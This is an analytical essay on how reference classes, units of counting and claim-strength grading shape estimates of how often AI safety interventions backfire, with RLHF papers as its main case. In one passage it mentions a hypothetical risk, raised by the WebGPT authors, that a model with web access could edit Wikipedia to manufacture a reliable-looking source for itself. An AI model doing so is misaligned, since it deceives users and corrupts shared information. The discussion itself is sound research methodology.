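# Choosing the reference class when counting AI safety interventions that backfired

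## Why the denominator decides the answer

AI safety is the field that tries to reduce harm from artificial intelligence. Its work includes developing methods for making AI systems behave as intended, testing for dangerous abilities, campaigning for regulation, making grants and founding new organisations. Some people in the field now argue that parts of this work made matters worse. A funder weighing the next grant, or a researcher choosing what to work on, might therefore ask what share of the AI safety actions that people once considered safe bets did harm.

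There seems to be no published count of how many AI safety interventions backfired out of a stated number of cases. *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* (Schmied, 2026) gives eight routes to harm, including activism that turns people against the cause, weak research that creates a false sense of security, and safety work that speeds up AI progress. The post opens with a remark by Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, from a July 2025 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. Karnofsky puts the odds of doing more good than harm at "worse than 51/49", and thinks people will always tend to overrate how robustly good their actions are. He is experienced, but his estimate does not come from a tally of past cases, and Schmied's list does not supply one.

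### The terms of the count

An intervention here is a deliberate action, research programme, grant, policy or campaign meant to reduce harm from AI. A standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People judge a model's answers, developers train a second "reward model" on those judgements, and the first model learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Schmied mentions RLHF as a long-standing worry because it may also have sped up AI progress, and people still dispute whether it did harm on balance.

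The sign of an intervention is positive if its net effect is good and negative if it is bad, compared with what would have happened without it. Writers in the field also use the word for forecasts. In *Quotes*, a compilation of recent remarks on how attempts to reduce AI risk can go wrong, Anthony DiGiovanni doubts that anyone can weigh the upsides and downsides precisely enough to call an intervention positive or negative in expectation without making an arbitrary call. A count of past cases concerns what happened, so a grant that had a nine in ten chance of helping but ended up doing harm belongs among the failures, even though it may have been a reasonable bet.

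An intervention backfires if its net effect is negative by the standard its supporters gave for it. A campaign that changed no law may have wasted its donors' money, but it backfired only if the law, or whatever else the campaigners cared about, ended up worse than it would have been without the campaign.

The reference class is the set of cases within which someone computes a frequency. The denominator is the number of cases in that set, whether or not they backfired, and the numerator is the number of those cases that someone has judged to be backfires.

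### Six backfires, three rates

Suppose a researcher finds six AI safety interventions that backfired. If they came from 10 celebrated projects, the rate is 60%. If they came from 60 interventions whose supporters had publicly argued that they were safe bets, the rate is 10%. If they came from 600 grants, papers and campaigns that anyone had ever called helpful, the rate is 1%.

A funder who hears that 60% of interventions backfired might stop trusting the field's favourites altogether, while one who hears 1% has little reason to change anything, even though the two could agree on every fact about the six cases. Disagreement over the numerator matters much less here. If one rater finds four backfires in the class of 60 and another finds eight, the rate goes from about 7% to about 13%, a factor of two. Widening the class from 10 cases to 600 changes the rate by a factor of sixty.

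A list of backfires can show that they happen and suggest how they come about. Calculating how common they are also requires a count of the interventions that did not backfire.

People who evaluate deployed AI systems face the same problem. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) explains that crash counts for automated cars are not estimates of risk unless the evaluator also defines the exposure, meaning the opportunities the cars had to crash. A system that drives more miles will have more failures even if it is no less reliable. Similarly, a grant-maker that has made hundreds of grants has had many more chances to fund an intervention that backfires than one that has made a dozen, and will probably have funded more of them.

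Lists of failures are also skewed by what people report. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of failures by AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own), draws on public disclosures. The largest block of records comes from one independent research site, and people seldom report safeguards that held. The paper therefore states that its counts should not be used to estimate incidence or prevalence. Accounts of AI safety backfires are probably skewed in the same way, since people have little reason to write about a research programme that did what its backers hoped.

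### What happened when medicine counted

Medicine has counts of a similar kind, and they show how much the choice of denominator matters. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) counts "medical reversals", practices that randomised trials found to be no better than a prior or lesser standard of care. It covers 7,036 original articles from the *Journal of the American Medical Association* and the *Lancet* for 2003 to 2017 and the *New England Journal of Medicine* for 2011 to 2017. Of these, 3,017 reported randomised trials of a medical practice. The review excluded 1,373 trials of novel practices and 1,229 trials of established practices with positive or inconclusive results, which left 415 candidates. Systematic reviews refuted 19 of them, leaving 396 reversals.

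*The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* (Haslam, Gill and colleagues, 2021) applied much the same method to three cancer journals for 2009 to 2018 and found 64 reversals. The table divides both totals by each available denominator. The papers report the 6%, the 4% and the upper of the two 13% figures; the other percentages are calculated from their numbers.

| Denominator | Herrera-Perez and colleagues: 396 reversals | Haslam and colleagues: 64 reversals |
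|---|---|---|
| All articles | 6% of 7,036 | 1% of 5,592 |
| All randomised trials | 13% of 3,017 | 4% of 1,542 |
| Trials of established practices | 24% of 1,644 | 13% of 495 |

Even the comparison between the two fields depends on the denominator. General medicine looks about five times as prone to reversal as oncology per article, about three times per trial, and less than twice per trial of an established practice.

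The choice of denominator can also change a conclusion. Haslam and colleagues describe their 4% as small and take it to suggest that most oncology practices in use have evidence behind them. But 1,047 of the 1,542 trials tested novel practices, which could not have become reversals because nobody had adopted them yet. The row for established practices, where the share is 13%, is more relevant to the claim. Even that row leaves out every practice in use that no trial in those journals tested.

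The parallel is imperfect in the numerator, because a reversal is not always a backfire. In one trial among the 396, newborns in Ghana who received vitamin A died at a rate not reliably different from those who received a placebo, so by the definition above the practice failed to help but did not backfire. In another, adults in a weight-loss programme who used a wearable tracker lost 3.5 kg over two years, while those without it lost 5.9 kg. The tracker did backfire, because it worsened the outcome it was meant to improve. A count restricted to harm would exclude cases like the vitamin A trial, so its percentages would be lower than those in the table.

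### One case belongs to many classes

Choosing between 10, 60 and 600 is an instance of an old puzzle in probability theory. The English logician John Venn described it in a treatise first published in 1866. He observed that every individual thing has an indefinite number of attributes and so belongs to an indefinite number of classes, none of which is marked as the one that matters. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach later named it the "problem of the reference class" in a 1949 passage, which *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) quotes. He wrote that to find the probability of a single event, one must first place it in a class, and that different classes yield different probabilities.

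John Smith, the man in Venn's examples, is thirty, lives in India and has cancer. Venn supposed that 98 in 100 men aged thirty live another year, compared with 90 in 100 residents of India and 20 in 100 men with cancer, so Smith's estimated chance of surviving the year depends on which class is used. Venn thought this a minor problem when one class contains another, because the wider class just fits Smith less well. The problem is worse when the classes only partly overlap. Suppose that living in Madeira harms nine out of ten English people and benefits nine out of ten people with consumption (tuberculosis), and that Smith is a consumptive Englishman. Both statistics can be true, but they support opposite decisions about whether he should go. They are compatible with nearly all consumptive English people dying there and with nearly all of them recovering.

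An AI safety intervention can belong to more than one reference class. RLHF, for example, was both a technical research programme and a safety method that made AI products more useful to customers. If one in twenty technical safety programmes backfired, but half of all safety methods with commercial value did (both figures are invented), a critic of RLHF would cite the second rate and a defender the first, and neither would have made an arithmetic error.

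### The narrowest class with enough data

Reichenbach's remedy was to use the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist, an idea Venn had largely anticipated. Members of a narrow class resemble the case at hand more closely, so their record is a better guide to it. But if the class is too narrow, it has too few members to give a stable frequency. Venn pictured an investigator widening the class by dropping one attribute at a time, until the gain in numbers no longer makes up for the loss in resemblance.

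Applied to AI safety, the rule soon leaves too few cases. Limiting the invented class of 600 to technical research leaves perhaps 200. Of those, 40 come from company laboratories, and nine of the 40 date from before 2020. Only one of the nine may be a method that learns from human judgements, and the backfire rate for a single case can only be 0% or 100%. The rule does not specify how many cases are enough, so somebody has to decide where to stop. When classes overlap but neither contains the other, there may also be no single narrowest class with usable data. Venn acknowledged this problem in his Madeira example. He thought a sensible adviser would go by the state of Smith's lungs rather than his place of birth, but that judgement draws on medical knowledge that the statistics alone do not contain.

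The freedom to choose a reference class invites abuse. *A Practical Solution to the Reference Class Problem*, a legal essay on disputes over matters such as poisoning claims, property values and drug smuggling, describes how statistics become manipulable if no principle favours some categories over others. It proposes borrowing from model selection, the branch of statistics that compares rival models of the same data. That approach is promising for house prices, where thousands of recorded sales can show which features of a house matter, but much less so where there are only a few dozen cases and people disagree about how most of them turned out.

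Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that the reference class problem extends beyond frequentism, the view that a probability is a frequency within some class. Many philosophers had treated it as a defect of that view. Hájek contended that versions of four other accounts have reference class problems of their own: the classical account, on which probability is a share of equally possible cases; the logical account, on which it is the degree to which evidence supports a hypothesis; the propensity account, on which it is a physical tendency; and the subjectivist account, on which it is a person's degree of belief. Other versions avoid these problems but leave it unclear why anyone should let probability guide reasoning or action. For example, a subjectivist who may hold any consistent set of beliefs never has to choose a class, but for the same reason gets no help from the record.

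Hájek then split the problem in two. The metaphysical part asks which class gives an event its one true probability. He argued that this question disappears once people accept that probability is always the probability of one thing given another, because then there is no single number to find. The epistemological part asks which of these conditional probabilities a person should rely on, and Hájek conceded that this question remains. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, makes a related point about medicine. Jonathan Fuller had proposed treating probabilities as degrees of belief about individual patients. Devanesan thinks this misidentifies the real difficulty, which is deciding which objective considerations should bear on the judgement.

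*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* holds that probabilities are constructed rather than discovered, and that the reference class problem is not a problem. This changes little in practice for someone counting backfires. Even if 60%, 10% and 1% are all legitimate results of different constructions, a person who publishes one of them still has to say how they constructed it.

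### Whether large numbers help

Roth and Tolbert (2025) offer the most encouraging recent result in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*. They distinguish the traditional problem of finding the probability for one individual from the problem of making predictions about many individuals at once, and argue that large numbers make the second problem easier.

Their argument is roughly that when two models disagree often enough, the disagreement can be used to find a reference class on which at least one of them is demonstrably wrong. For example, a hospital has two statistical models that predict which patients will need readmission. Both match the records on every group of patients that anyone has thought to check, yet they differ by more than 5 percentage points for at least 5% of patients. The hospital can split the patients on whom they differ into those for whom model A predicts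 the higher risk and those for whom model B does. One of these groups must contain at least 2.5% of all patients. Within it, the models' average predictions are more than 5 points apart, so whatever share of the group actually returned to hospital, at least one model is off by more than 2.5 points. The hospital can then correct that model.

Each correction reduces the model's squared error, the average squared gap between prediction and outcome. If *ε* is the disagreement the hospital will tolerate (0.05 here), each reduction is on the order of *ε*³. Squared error cannot fall below zero, so the corrections must end after on the order of 1/*ε*³ rounds. By then the two models make nearly the same predictions for nearly all patients, so the hospital never has to choose arbitrarily between two equally well-supported models that treat many patients differently.

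However, Roth and Tolbert say the procedure needs up to about 34,000 records for a tolerance of 5 points, 95% confidence and models that are already fairly accurate. They also say that statistical tools of this kind cannot settle the probability for a single patient.

A count of AI safety backfires is much closer to the single patient's case than to the hospital's. In the invented class of 60, 2.5% of the cases would be one or two interventions. The hospital also knows who came back, but there is no agreed record of which interventions did harm. The funder who asked the question is usually deciding on one proposal, and applying a past rate to it takes a further inference that has its own problems.

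The count is easier than the philosophers' problem in one respect, because it describes the past and doesn't have to find the true probability of anything. Once the class is fixed, six out of 60 is 10%. But the class still has to match the question, and it has to be chosen before anyone knows which choice will produce a high rate.

### The choices that fix the class

For the funder's question, five choices largely determine the denominator. One is the unit of counting. RLHF adds one case if it counts as a single research programme, but hundreds if every paper and grant within it counts separately. Another is the claim that people made for the intervention. "Safe bet" might mean robustly positive (good across all plausible views and scenarios) or only good on average, and the stricter reading will admit fewer cases.

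Venn noticed that if an insurer published separate tables for English and for consumptive travellers to Madeira, consumptive English people would insure under whichever heading was cheaper, making both tables inaccurate. Publishing a backfire rate for "robustly positive" projects could similarly distort grant applications, because applicants would learn to use or avoid the phrase. Claims that people made before any such rate existed are safer to use.

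It also matters who called an intervention a safe bet, and when. Its founders will do so far more readily than a sceptical outsider would, and an action that looked safe to nearly everyone in one year may have had many critics three years later. The remaining choice, the test of harm, mainly affects the numerator, but it also changes the denominator if cases that nobody can judge are left out. If nobody can judge 20 of the 60 hypothetical interventions, six backfires are 10% of the class with those 20 included and 15% without them.

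## What counts as one intervention

The unit of counting is the kind of thing that gets its own row in the list of cases. To judge whether an intervention backfired, a rater has to know when it happened, who did it and what would have happened without it. Six units are plausible for AI safety, and they differ in how easily a rater can judge these three things.

| Unit | Date | Responsibility | The world without it |
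|---|---|---|---|
| Single decision, such as releasing a model | The day of the decision | The people who decided, if records name them | The option they turned down |
| Paper or grant | Publication or award | Its authors, or the funder and recipient | Someone else publishes something similar later, or the money goes elsewhere |
| Research agenda (connected work on one approach) | A founding document, if there is one; rarely an end date | Its proposers, and less clearly the people who took it up | The same researchers work on something else, and nobody knows what |
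| Organisation | Its founding | Founders, funders and staff, in unknown shares | The same people work elsewhere, perhaps on the same things |
| Policy | Adoption and entry into force | The body that adopted it, and less clearly those who campaigned for it | Sometimes visible in places that did not adopt it |
| Whole movement | No agreed start | Nobody in particular | A guess about decades of history |

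Small units are easier to date and attribute, but many made so little difference that nobody can tell whether it was good or bad. Large units made a difference, but they mix good work with bad. A whole movement also can't give a useful frequency, because it counts as only one case.

### One history, three rates

The same history can give different backfire rates depending on whether we count agendas, papers or organisations. In an invented example, a field has 12 research agendas, 60 papers and 10 organisations. One agenda backfired, so the rate by agenda is 1 in 12, or about 8%. That agenda produced 20 of the 60 papers, so the rate by paper is 33%. Two of the 10 organisations pursued it, so the rate by organisation is 20%.

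The two higher figures assume that if the agenda backfired, so did every paper and organisation connected with it. Perhaps three of the 20 papers did all the damage and hardly anyone read most of the others. A rater who judged each paper separately would then count 3 backfires in 60 papers, or 5%. The two organisations may also have done more good through their other work than harm through this agenda. In that case, no organisation backfired overall, and 20% is only the share that hosted an agenda that did.

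The 8% is the relevant rate for a funder choosing between agendas. Someone who funds individual papers needs a rate per paper, but the 33% is unsuitable because it isn't based on a separate verdict for each paper.

### The RLHF papers

RLHF is a good test of the unit of counting because it began as a technique for video games and within about five years was part of a mass-market product. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of one- to two-second clips of an AI agent playing Atari games or controlling a simulated robot, and asked which they preferred. They trained a reward model on the answers, and about an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. The paper says that communicating human goals better would be a significant step towards addressing worries about misaligned AI.

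*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) extended the method to language. The OpenAI researchers trained a version of the language model GPT-2 to continue stories in a given style, using 5,000 human comparisons, and to summarise texts, using 60,000. They argued that learning rewards for language was a key to making reinforcement learning "practical and safe for real-world tasks". OpenAI published another paper on summaries in 2020.

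The next works came close together:

- **December 2021, WebGPT.** Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, taught OpenAI's larger model GPT-3 to search the web and cite what it found. Their safety case was about reducing false statements.
- **March 2022, InstructGPT.** Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used RLHF to make GPT-3 follow users' instructions. Their labellers preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.
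- **April 2022, Anthropic's assistant.** Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, collected separate judgements of helpfulness and harm, and argued that large models could become safer at almost no cost to their abilities.
- **September 2022, DeepMind's Sparrow.** Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, split good behaviour into 23 rules. People who set out to make Sparrow break a particular rule succeeded in 8% of conversations.
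- **November 2022, ChatGPT.** OpenAI (2022) announced that it had used the same methods as for InstructGPT, with slight differences in how it collected the data.

There is a good argument for treating all this work as one case. Ouyang and colleagues describe InstructGPT as part of a "broader research program" that includes the 2017, 2019 and 2020 papers. *What just happened?*, a critical essay by a former DeepMind and OpenAI researcher, traces a single line of work from the early RLHF experiments to ChatGPT. It quotes someone close to the team who described ChatGPT as "WebGPT minus the Web".

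But the works differ in aim, organisation and even method. WebGPT's best model learned to imitate people using a browser, then produced 64 answers to each question, from which a reward model picked the best. It did not use reinforcement learning, and adding it brought no significant further benefit. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) nevertheless lists WebGPT among the applications of RLHF. WebGPT belongs there only if the defining feature of RLHF is a reward model trained on human judgements rather than reinforcement learning. Bai and colleagues also stress that they trained for harmlessness and the InstructGPT team did not.

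Whether a verdict on one work applies to the others depends on how the harm came about. Leaving aside whether RLHF did net harm, suppose the damage came from rewarding models for pleasing their judges. The verdict would then apply to all of these works, including WebGPT, where the reward model chose the answers. If the damage came instead from a commercial race that ChatGPT set off, the verdict applies to the release, and to the earlier papers only to the extent that ChatGPT depended on them. Nakano and colleagues discuss another risk, from giving a model live access to the web. A model that could fill in forms might edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking source for itself. They judged this risk very low for WebGPT, which could only send searches and follow links. If WebGPT's web access had led to harm, the verdict might also apply to Sparrow, which used Google Search, but not to InstructGPT.

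It is hard to say how far ChatGPT depended on the 2017 paper. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge following the same basic approach as papers from 2012 and 2014, and describe their main contribution as scaling it up. Lambert starts his history with TAMER, an earlier system in which people scored an agent's actions. Ziegler and colleagues mention another group that was training a summariser on human evaluations at the same time. So without the 2017 paper the method would probably have arrived anyway, though perhaps later. A rater could reasonably decide that releasing ChatGPT did harm and that the 2017 paper made little difference. The rater should therefore judge the works separately unless they can show that the harm came through something the works share.

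### Nested cases

An agenda contains papers, an organisation runs agendas, and a grant may pay for any of them. A researcher who gathers cases from essays and interviews will find critics attacking all of these, and may put them all in one list. In the invented field, a list of every agenda, paper and organisation has 82 rows. If the researcher counts the bad agenda's 20 papers and two organisations as backfires along with the agenda itself, 23 of the rows are backfires, or 28%. That figure is not a meaningful backfire rate, because it counts one failure 23 times and also counts the successes at several levels.

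The remedy is to make sure no row contains another. Rows can be different kinds of things, so a grant and a law can both be listed if neither is part of the other. But if a paper has its own row, the agenda it belongs to should not have one.

### Cases with a shared cause

Rows that do not overlap can still be related because some of the same people worked on them. Of the six people who wrote the 2017 paper, Paul Christiano and Jan Leike also worked on InstructGPT, and Tom Brown and Dario Amodei worked on Anthropic's assistant. Geoffrey Irving co-wrote the 2019 paper at OpenAI and the Sparrow paper at DeepMind. Nine of WebGPT's 18 authors appear in the credits for ChatGPT.

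The companies shared arguments as well as people. According to *What just happened?*, safety-minded researchers at rival companies justified their work by saying that someone else would do it anyway, when that someone else was most likely another group of safety-minded researchers making the same argument. If the argument was wrong, several companies made the same mistake.

Six backfires with a common cause are weaker evidence about AI safety work in general than six unrelated ones, because they may show only that one idea was bad. A researcher can correct for this statistically when calculating a rate, but only if they have recorded which rows in the dataset are related. The simplest way to do that is to give each row a family label, such as "RLHF", before anyone judges the outcomes.

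### Small and huge effects

A plain count gives a little-read paper the same weight as the launch of ChatGPT. The obvious alternatives are to weight each case by the money spent on it or by the size of its effect.

Budgets are set before outcomes are known, so weighting interventions by money prevents anyone from adjusting the weights to suit a conclusion. A money-weighted rate also tells a funder what share of past spending went to interventions that backfired. But cost is a poor guide to importance. The final training stage of the largest InstructGPT model used 60 petaflop/s-days of computing (one is a day's work for a machine doing a million billion operations per second), less than 2% of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3. Yet Ouyang and colleagues concluded that RLHF did more to make models helpful to users than a hundredfold increase in size. Many budgets are also private, and it is unclear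 whether InstructGPT's should include a share of the cost of GPT-3, on which it was built.

Weighting by effect looks better in principle, since effects are what people care about. But nobody has measured them, and one disputed estimate can change the result substantially. Suppose the 12 invented agendas cost $100 million in total, including $5 million for the harmful one. Suppose also that a rater assigns 60 units of good to the other 11 combined and 40 units of harm to the harmful one. The backfire rate is then 8% by plain count, 5% by money and 40% by effect. A second rater who agrees on everything except the size of the harm, and puts it at four units, gets 6% by effect.

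The size of an effect and its sign are also separate judgements. *What just happened?* calls the launch of ChatGPT one of the most accelerating events in the history of AI, but its author says they are not confident that speeding up AI has been bad for the world. If interventions were weighted by effect, a case like this would dominate the total, and the backfire rate would mostly reflect each rater's view of the launch.

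The plain count of interventions should come first, with a rate weighted by money beside it where budgets are known. The size of the effects still matters, because one enormous backfire can outweigh many small successes. A frequency doesn't show this, so estimates of effect are better given case by case.

### The smallest unit with its own public case

A defensible rule is to count the smallest unit for which someone published a separate argument that this particular paper, grant, policy or release would help reduce harm from AI. Whether an intervention backfired depends on the standard its supporters gave, so something nobody argued for separately has no standard of its own to fail. A published argument also has a date and usually has named authors, and a coder can find it without knowing how things turned out. Whether the argument amounted to calling the intervention a safe bet is a further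 test.

Under this rule, the 2017 and 2019 works, WebGPT, InstructGPT, Anthropic's assistant and Sparrow each get a row. InstructGPT's three model sizes do not get separate rows, because nobody made a separate safety case for each. ChatGPT is borderline, because OpenAI called the release the latest step in deploying "increasingly safe and useful AI systems" and hoped that users would reveal problems it did not know about. A lenient coder would accept that as a safety case, while a strict one would call it a product description. The coding rules have to settle such cases in advance.

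The rule favours interventions that people wrote about, so a private grant or an internal decision with large consequences may never get a row, while a group that adds a paragraph on safety to every paper gets many. It also leaves out claims made only for a research agenda as a whole. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) set out such an agenda, and Ouyang and colleagues cite it as one of several proposals that build on RLHF to align superhuman systems. Once the individual papers have rows, the agenda loses its own, so nobody judges the larger proposal.

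Counting small units separately can also hide joint effects. Suppose three companies each develop the same harmful method, and any one of them would have been enough to spread it. If only one had held back, the harm would have been almost as great, so none of the three backfired when judged alone. But together they did great harm, which would have been avoided if all three had held back.

A second count that gives each family of related cases one row and one verdict helps with both problems, and it can produce a very different rate. Suppose, purely to illustrate the arithmetic, that the six backfires in the earlier invented class of 60 were the six RLHF works. If each work has its own row, the rate is 10%. If the six form one family and the other 54 cases are unrelated, the rate is one in 55, or about 2%.

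## What it means to present an action as robustly positive

"Net positive", "low-risk", "no-regret" and "robustly good" are different claims, though they can all sound like ways of calling an action a safe bet, and some are compatible with serious harm. Someone counting safe bets that backfired has to decide which claim qualifies an intervention for the denominator, and how to recognise that claim in its supporters' writing.

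### Five claims that sound alike

Let *D* be the difference an action makes, meaning the value of what happens with it minus the value of what would have happened without it. *D* depends on the scenario *s* (how the facts turn out) and the worldview *w* (a set of values, plus a probability for each scenario). Let *M*(*w*) be the average of *D* over all scenarios, weighted by the probabilities in *w*, and let *u* be the speaker's worldview.

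| Claim | Formal statement | An action that meets it | What the same action fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good in expectation | *M*(*u*) > 0 | A grant with a 40% chance of great good and a 20% chance of equally great harm | Small downside |
| Good on every plausible worldview | *M*(*w*) > 0 for every plausible *w* | Research that every camp expects to help, though it might draw people away from a better approach | No regret |
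| No regret (no worse than inaction) | *D*(*s*, *u*) ≥ 0 for every plausible *s* | A grant that will either help a little or do nothing | Better than the alternatives, if the same money could do more elsewhere |
| Small downside | *D*(*s*, *u*) ≥ −*L* for every plausible *s*, where *L* is a small loss | A cheap workshop that will almost certainly teach nobody anything | Good in expectation |
| Better than the alternatives | *M*(*u*) is higher than for any other option on offer | The least dangerous way to release a model, when every release plan does harm and the company has ruled out holding it back | Good in expectation |

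The grant in the top row comes from Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, in which Luke Muehlhauser, who led that grantmaking, compares two imaginary grants of $1 million. One has a 40% chance of creating 100 units of benefit and otherwise does nothing, so it is worth 40 units on average. The other has the same chance of success but also a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm, so it is worth 20 units on average. A funder willing to pay $50,000 per unit would make either grant, and could truthfully call both net positive.

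Averaging can also hide disagreement between worldviews. *Quotes* includes a remark by Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, that similarly informed people put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control over AI anywhere from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2. Suppose a law lets only a few companies build advanced AI. It cuts the chance of losing control by a tenth but adds one percentage point to the chance that a small group seizes power, and the two outcomes are equally bad. Someone who starts at 1 in 2 will think the law removes five points of risk and adds one, while someone who starts at 1 in 1,000 will think it removes only a hundredth of a point and adds one. The law is good in expectation for a person who gives each view equal weight, but it isn't good on every plausible worldview.

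A claim that an action is "no regret" needs to specify which uncertainty the action is robust to. In climate policy, the phrase usually describes measures that would pay for themselves through benefits such as lower energy bills, even if they did nothing for the climate. That protects only against being wrong about whether the measures help the climate. In his 2025 80,000 Hours interview, Holden Karnofsky also disputed the common assumption that keeping options open is harmless in policy. He argued that giving a government the power to go either way is not neutral, because nobody knows who will hold office later or what they will do with that power.

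*Superintelligence 29*, reading-group notes on the last chapter of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, defines "robustly positive" loosely, as good in many scenarios and on many moral views. "Many" is weaker than "every plausible", so an action that looks terrible on a few views could still qualify. One commenter objected that preferring robust actions to those with the best expected value sounds like mere dislike of ambiguity, but also saw a better reason for the preference. If people habitually overestimate the benefits of their projects and underestimate the harms, they will overrate the less robust ones.

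### A claim-strength scale

Supporters seldom write in formulas, so coders need a way to match ordinary wording to one of these claims. The scale below grades how much harm a writer has ruled out. Coders should record "small downside" and "better than the alternatives" separately, each as a yes or no, because the first is about the size of the worst loss and the second is a comparison with other options.

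| Grade | Typical wording | What the writer is committed to |
|---|---|---|
| 0. No claim | "We study how models plan" | Nothing about effects |
| 1. Worth trying | "Could help", "promising" | Some chance of benefit |
| 2. Net positive | "Good on balance", "will make AI safer" | Good in expectation |
| 3. Clearly positive | "Clearly valuable" | Good in expectation, with little doubt about it |
| 4. Robustly positive | "Robustly helpful", "good on either view" | Good on every plausible worldview |
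| 5. Good whatever happens | "Cannot hurt" | No harm in any plausible scenario, on any plausible worldview |

A hedge affects the grade only when it concerns whether the action does more good than harm. "This may do more harm than good" rules out the upper grades, but "This may achieve very little" is compatible with any grade, since an action can be both harmless and useless. Careful writers attach "I think" or "seems" to nearly everything, so a coder should note those words but not change the grade because of them. "Might help" is a weaker claim than "I think it helps" and belongs at "worth trying". If the writer sets a condition, the grade covers only interventions that meet it, and coders have to judge whether an intervention does so without knowing how it turned out.

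When a writer lists downsides, the coder should separate costs from ways the project could do net harm. Admitting that a project is expensive doesn't affect the grade. Admitting that it could speed up a dangerous race always rules out the top grade, and limits the grade to "net positive" unless the writer also argues that the benefits clearly outweigh this danger (grade 3) or do so on every plausible view (grade 4).

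### When the writer says nothing about risk

Many endorsements mention no danger. A researcher writes that a method will make AI systems safer, describes the experiments and stops. This omission does not necessarily amount to a claim that the method is robustly positive. Abstracts and funding proposals often leave out risks because space is short and they are meant to persuade. Other researchers may never have thought about how the work could backfire, and someone who has not considered rival worldviews can hardly have claimed that an action is good on all of them. One could still argue that the omission is a robustness claim in practice, because readers take a recommendation without a warning to mean that there is nothing to warn about.

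Silence about risk should therefore not count as a robustness claim by itself. An unhedged endorsement gets "net positive", or "clearly positive" if the wording is that strong, plus a mark showing that the writer did not discuss risk. The one exception is when a writer explains that many actions look good on one view and harmful on another, then presents this action as different without naming any danger. That contrast implies that the action is good on both views, so it gets "robustly positive" unless the writer elsewhere expresses doubt that the action is positive.

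The decision greatly changes the class. Suppose coders go back to the 60 invented interventions, six of which backfired, and read what supporters wrote. Supporters hedged or named a danger for 14 of them, one of which backfired. They explicitly claimed robustness for four, one of which backfired. They did not mention risk for the other 42, four of which backfired. Ten of those 42, including two that backfired, involve the kind of contrast just described.

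| What counts as a robustness claim | Cases | Backfires | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit claims only | 4 | 1 | 25% |
| Explicit claims and silence with contrast | 14 | 3 | 21% |
| Explicit claims and all silence | 46 | 5 | 11% |

Counting every case of silence makes the class more than eleven times as large and cuts the rate by more than half. With other invented numbers, the rate could just as easily have risen. Changing the verdict on a single case would also move the 25% to 0% or 50%.

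### Grading real texts

Karnofsky (2021) explicitly presents some actions as robustly helpful in *How to make the best of the most important century?* He contrasts a "caution" frame, whose supporters fear that people will build powerful AI recklessly, with a "competition" frame, whose supporters care most about who builds it first. Actions that look important in one frame often look harmful in the other. He finds it very hard to tell whether starting a new AI lab, or campaigning for more safeguards, makes a good long-run future more likely. Under the heading "Robustly helpful actions", he still lists some that "do seem clearly valuable", including technical alignment research, strategy research, and building a community of people who take the risks seriously.

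This is "robustly positive" on the scale, with "seem" noted as a hedge. His first example of technical research is training AI systems to use human feedback when they summarise texts, the line of work that Ziegler and colleagues had begun at OpenAI. So a prominent funder publicly called an early form of RLHF robustly helpful 14 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The grade should cover only the examples he named. He could not have been vouching for InstructGPT, which came out the following March.

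Karnofsky's next post in the series, *Call to Vigilance*, urges readers to take "whatever robustly good actions you can today". The wording is just as strong, but he doesn't apply it to any particular project, so it adds nothing to the denominator.

Muehlhauser was more guarded in a 2021 essay about "intermediate goals", meaning changes that someone might pursue on the way to a good outcome from AI. After hundreds of hours of discussion with other veterans of the field, he found "very little consensus" on which of these goals were even net positive for the long-run future. Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe, for example, might reduce the risk of catastrophe, or might increase it by favouring countries with lower safety standards. Yet he described a few goals as clearly worth pursuing, including some lines of alignment research and making people more aware of how hard it is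 to be sure that an advanced AI system is safe.

"Clearly worth pursuing" gets grade 3, "clearly positive". It doesn't get the next grade up, despite the contrast with all the doubtful goals, because Muehlhauser didn't call these goals robustly good. He had that stronger wording available, since he wrote in the same essay that research had not made it much clearer which goals were robustly good. Some months earlier, in the post for Open Philanthropy, he had described much the same category as goals that "will improve expected transformative AI outcomes", which gets only "net positive". He added in the notes that Open Philanthropy had no concrete list of such goals because its views were still changing. Whether a reference class includes the same funder's support for much the same work can therefore depend on which document the coder reads.

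In the October 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Karnofsky used alignment research as an example of something that "seems really nice" but could do great harm, by drawing people away from an approach that would have worked or giving them a false sense of security. He said he would probably argue with almost anyone who was convinced that their own work was definitely positive. He still called AI safety a great cause to work in, so his view of alignment research now counts as "net positive" at most, compared with "robustly positive" four years earlier.

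Karnofsky's estimate that a person's odds of doing good are barely better than even is not one of the five claims. An action with a 51% chance of gaining one unit and a 49% chance of losing two is more likely to help than to harm, but it loses 0.47 units on average. The odds also depend on how far ahead one looks. Karnofsky accepted that 60/40 was more reasonable for work with a smaller scope, and said that even handing out bed nets against malaria comes very close to 50/50 if one counts the effects on all future generations. By that standard, hardly anyone could claim that any action is robustly positive. Coders should therefore record the time horizon the supporters intended and interpret the claim over that horizon.

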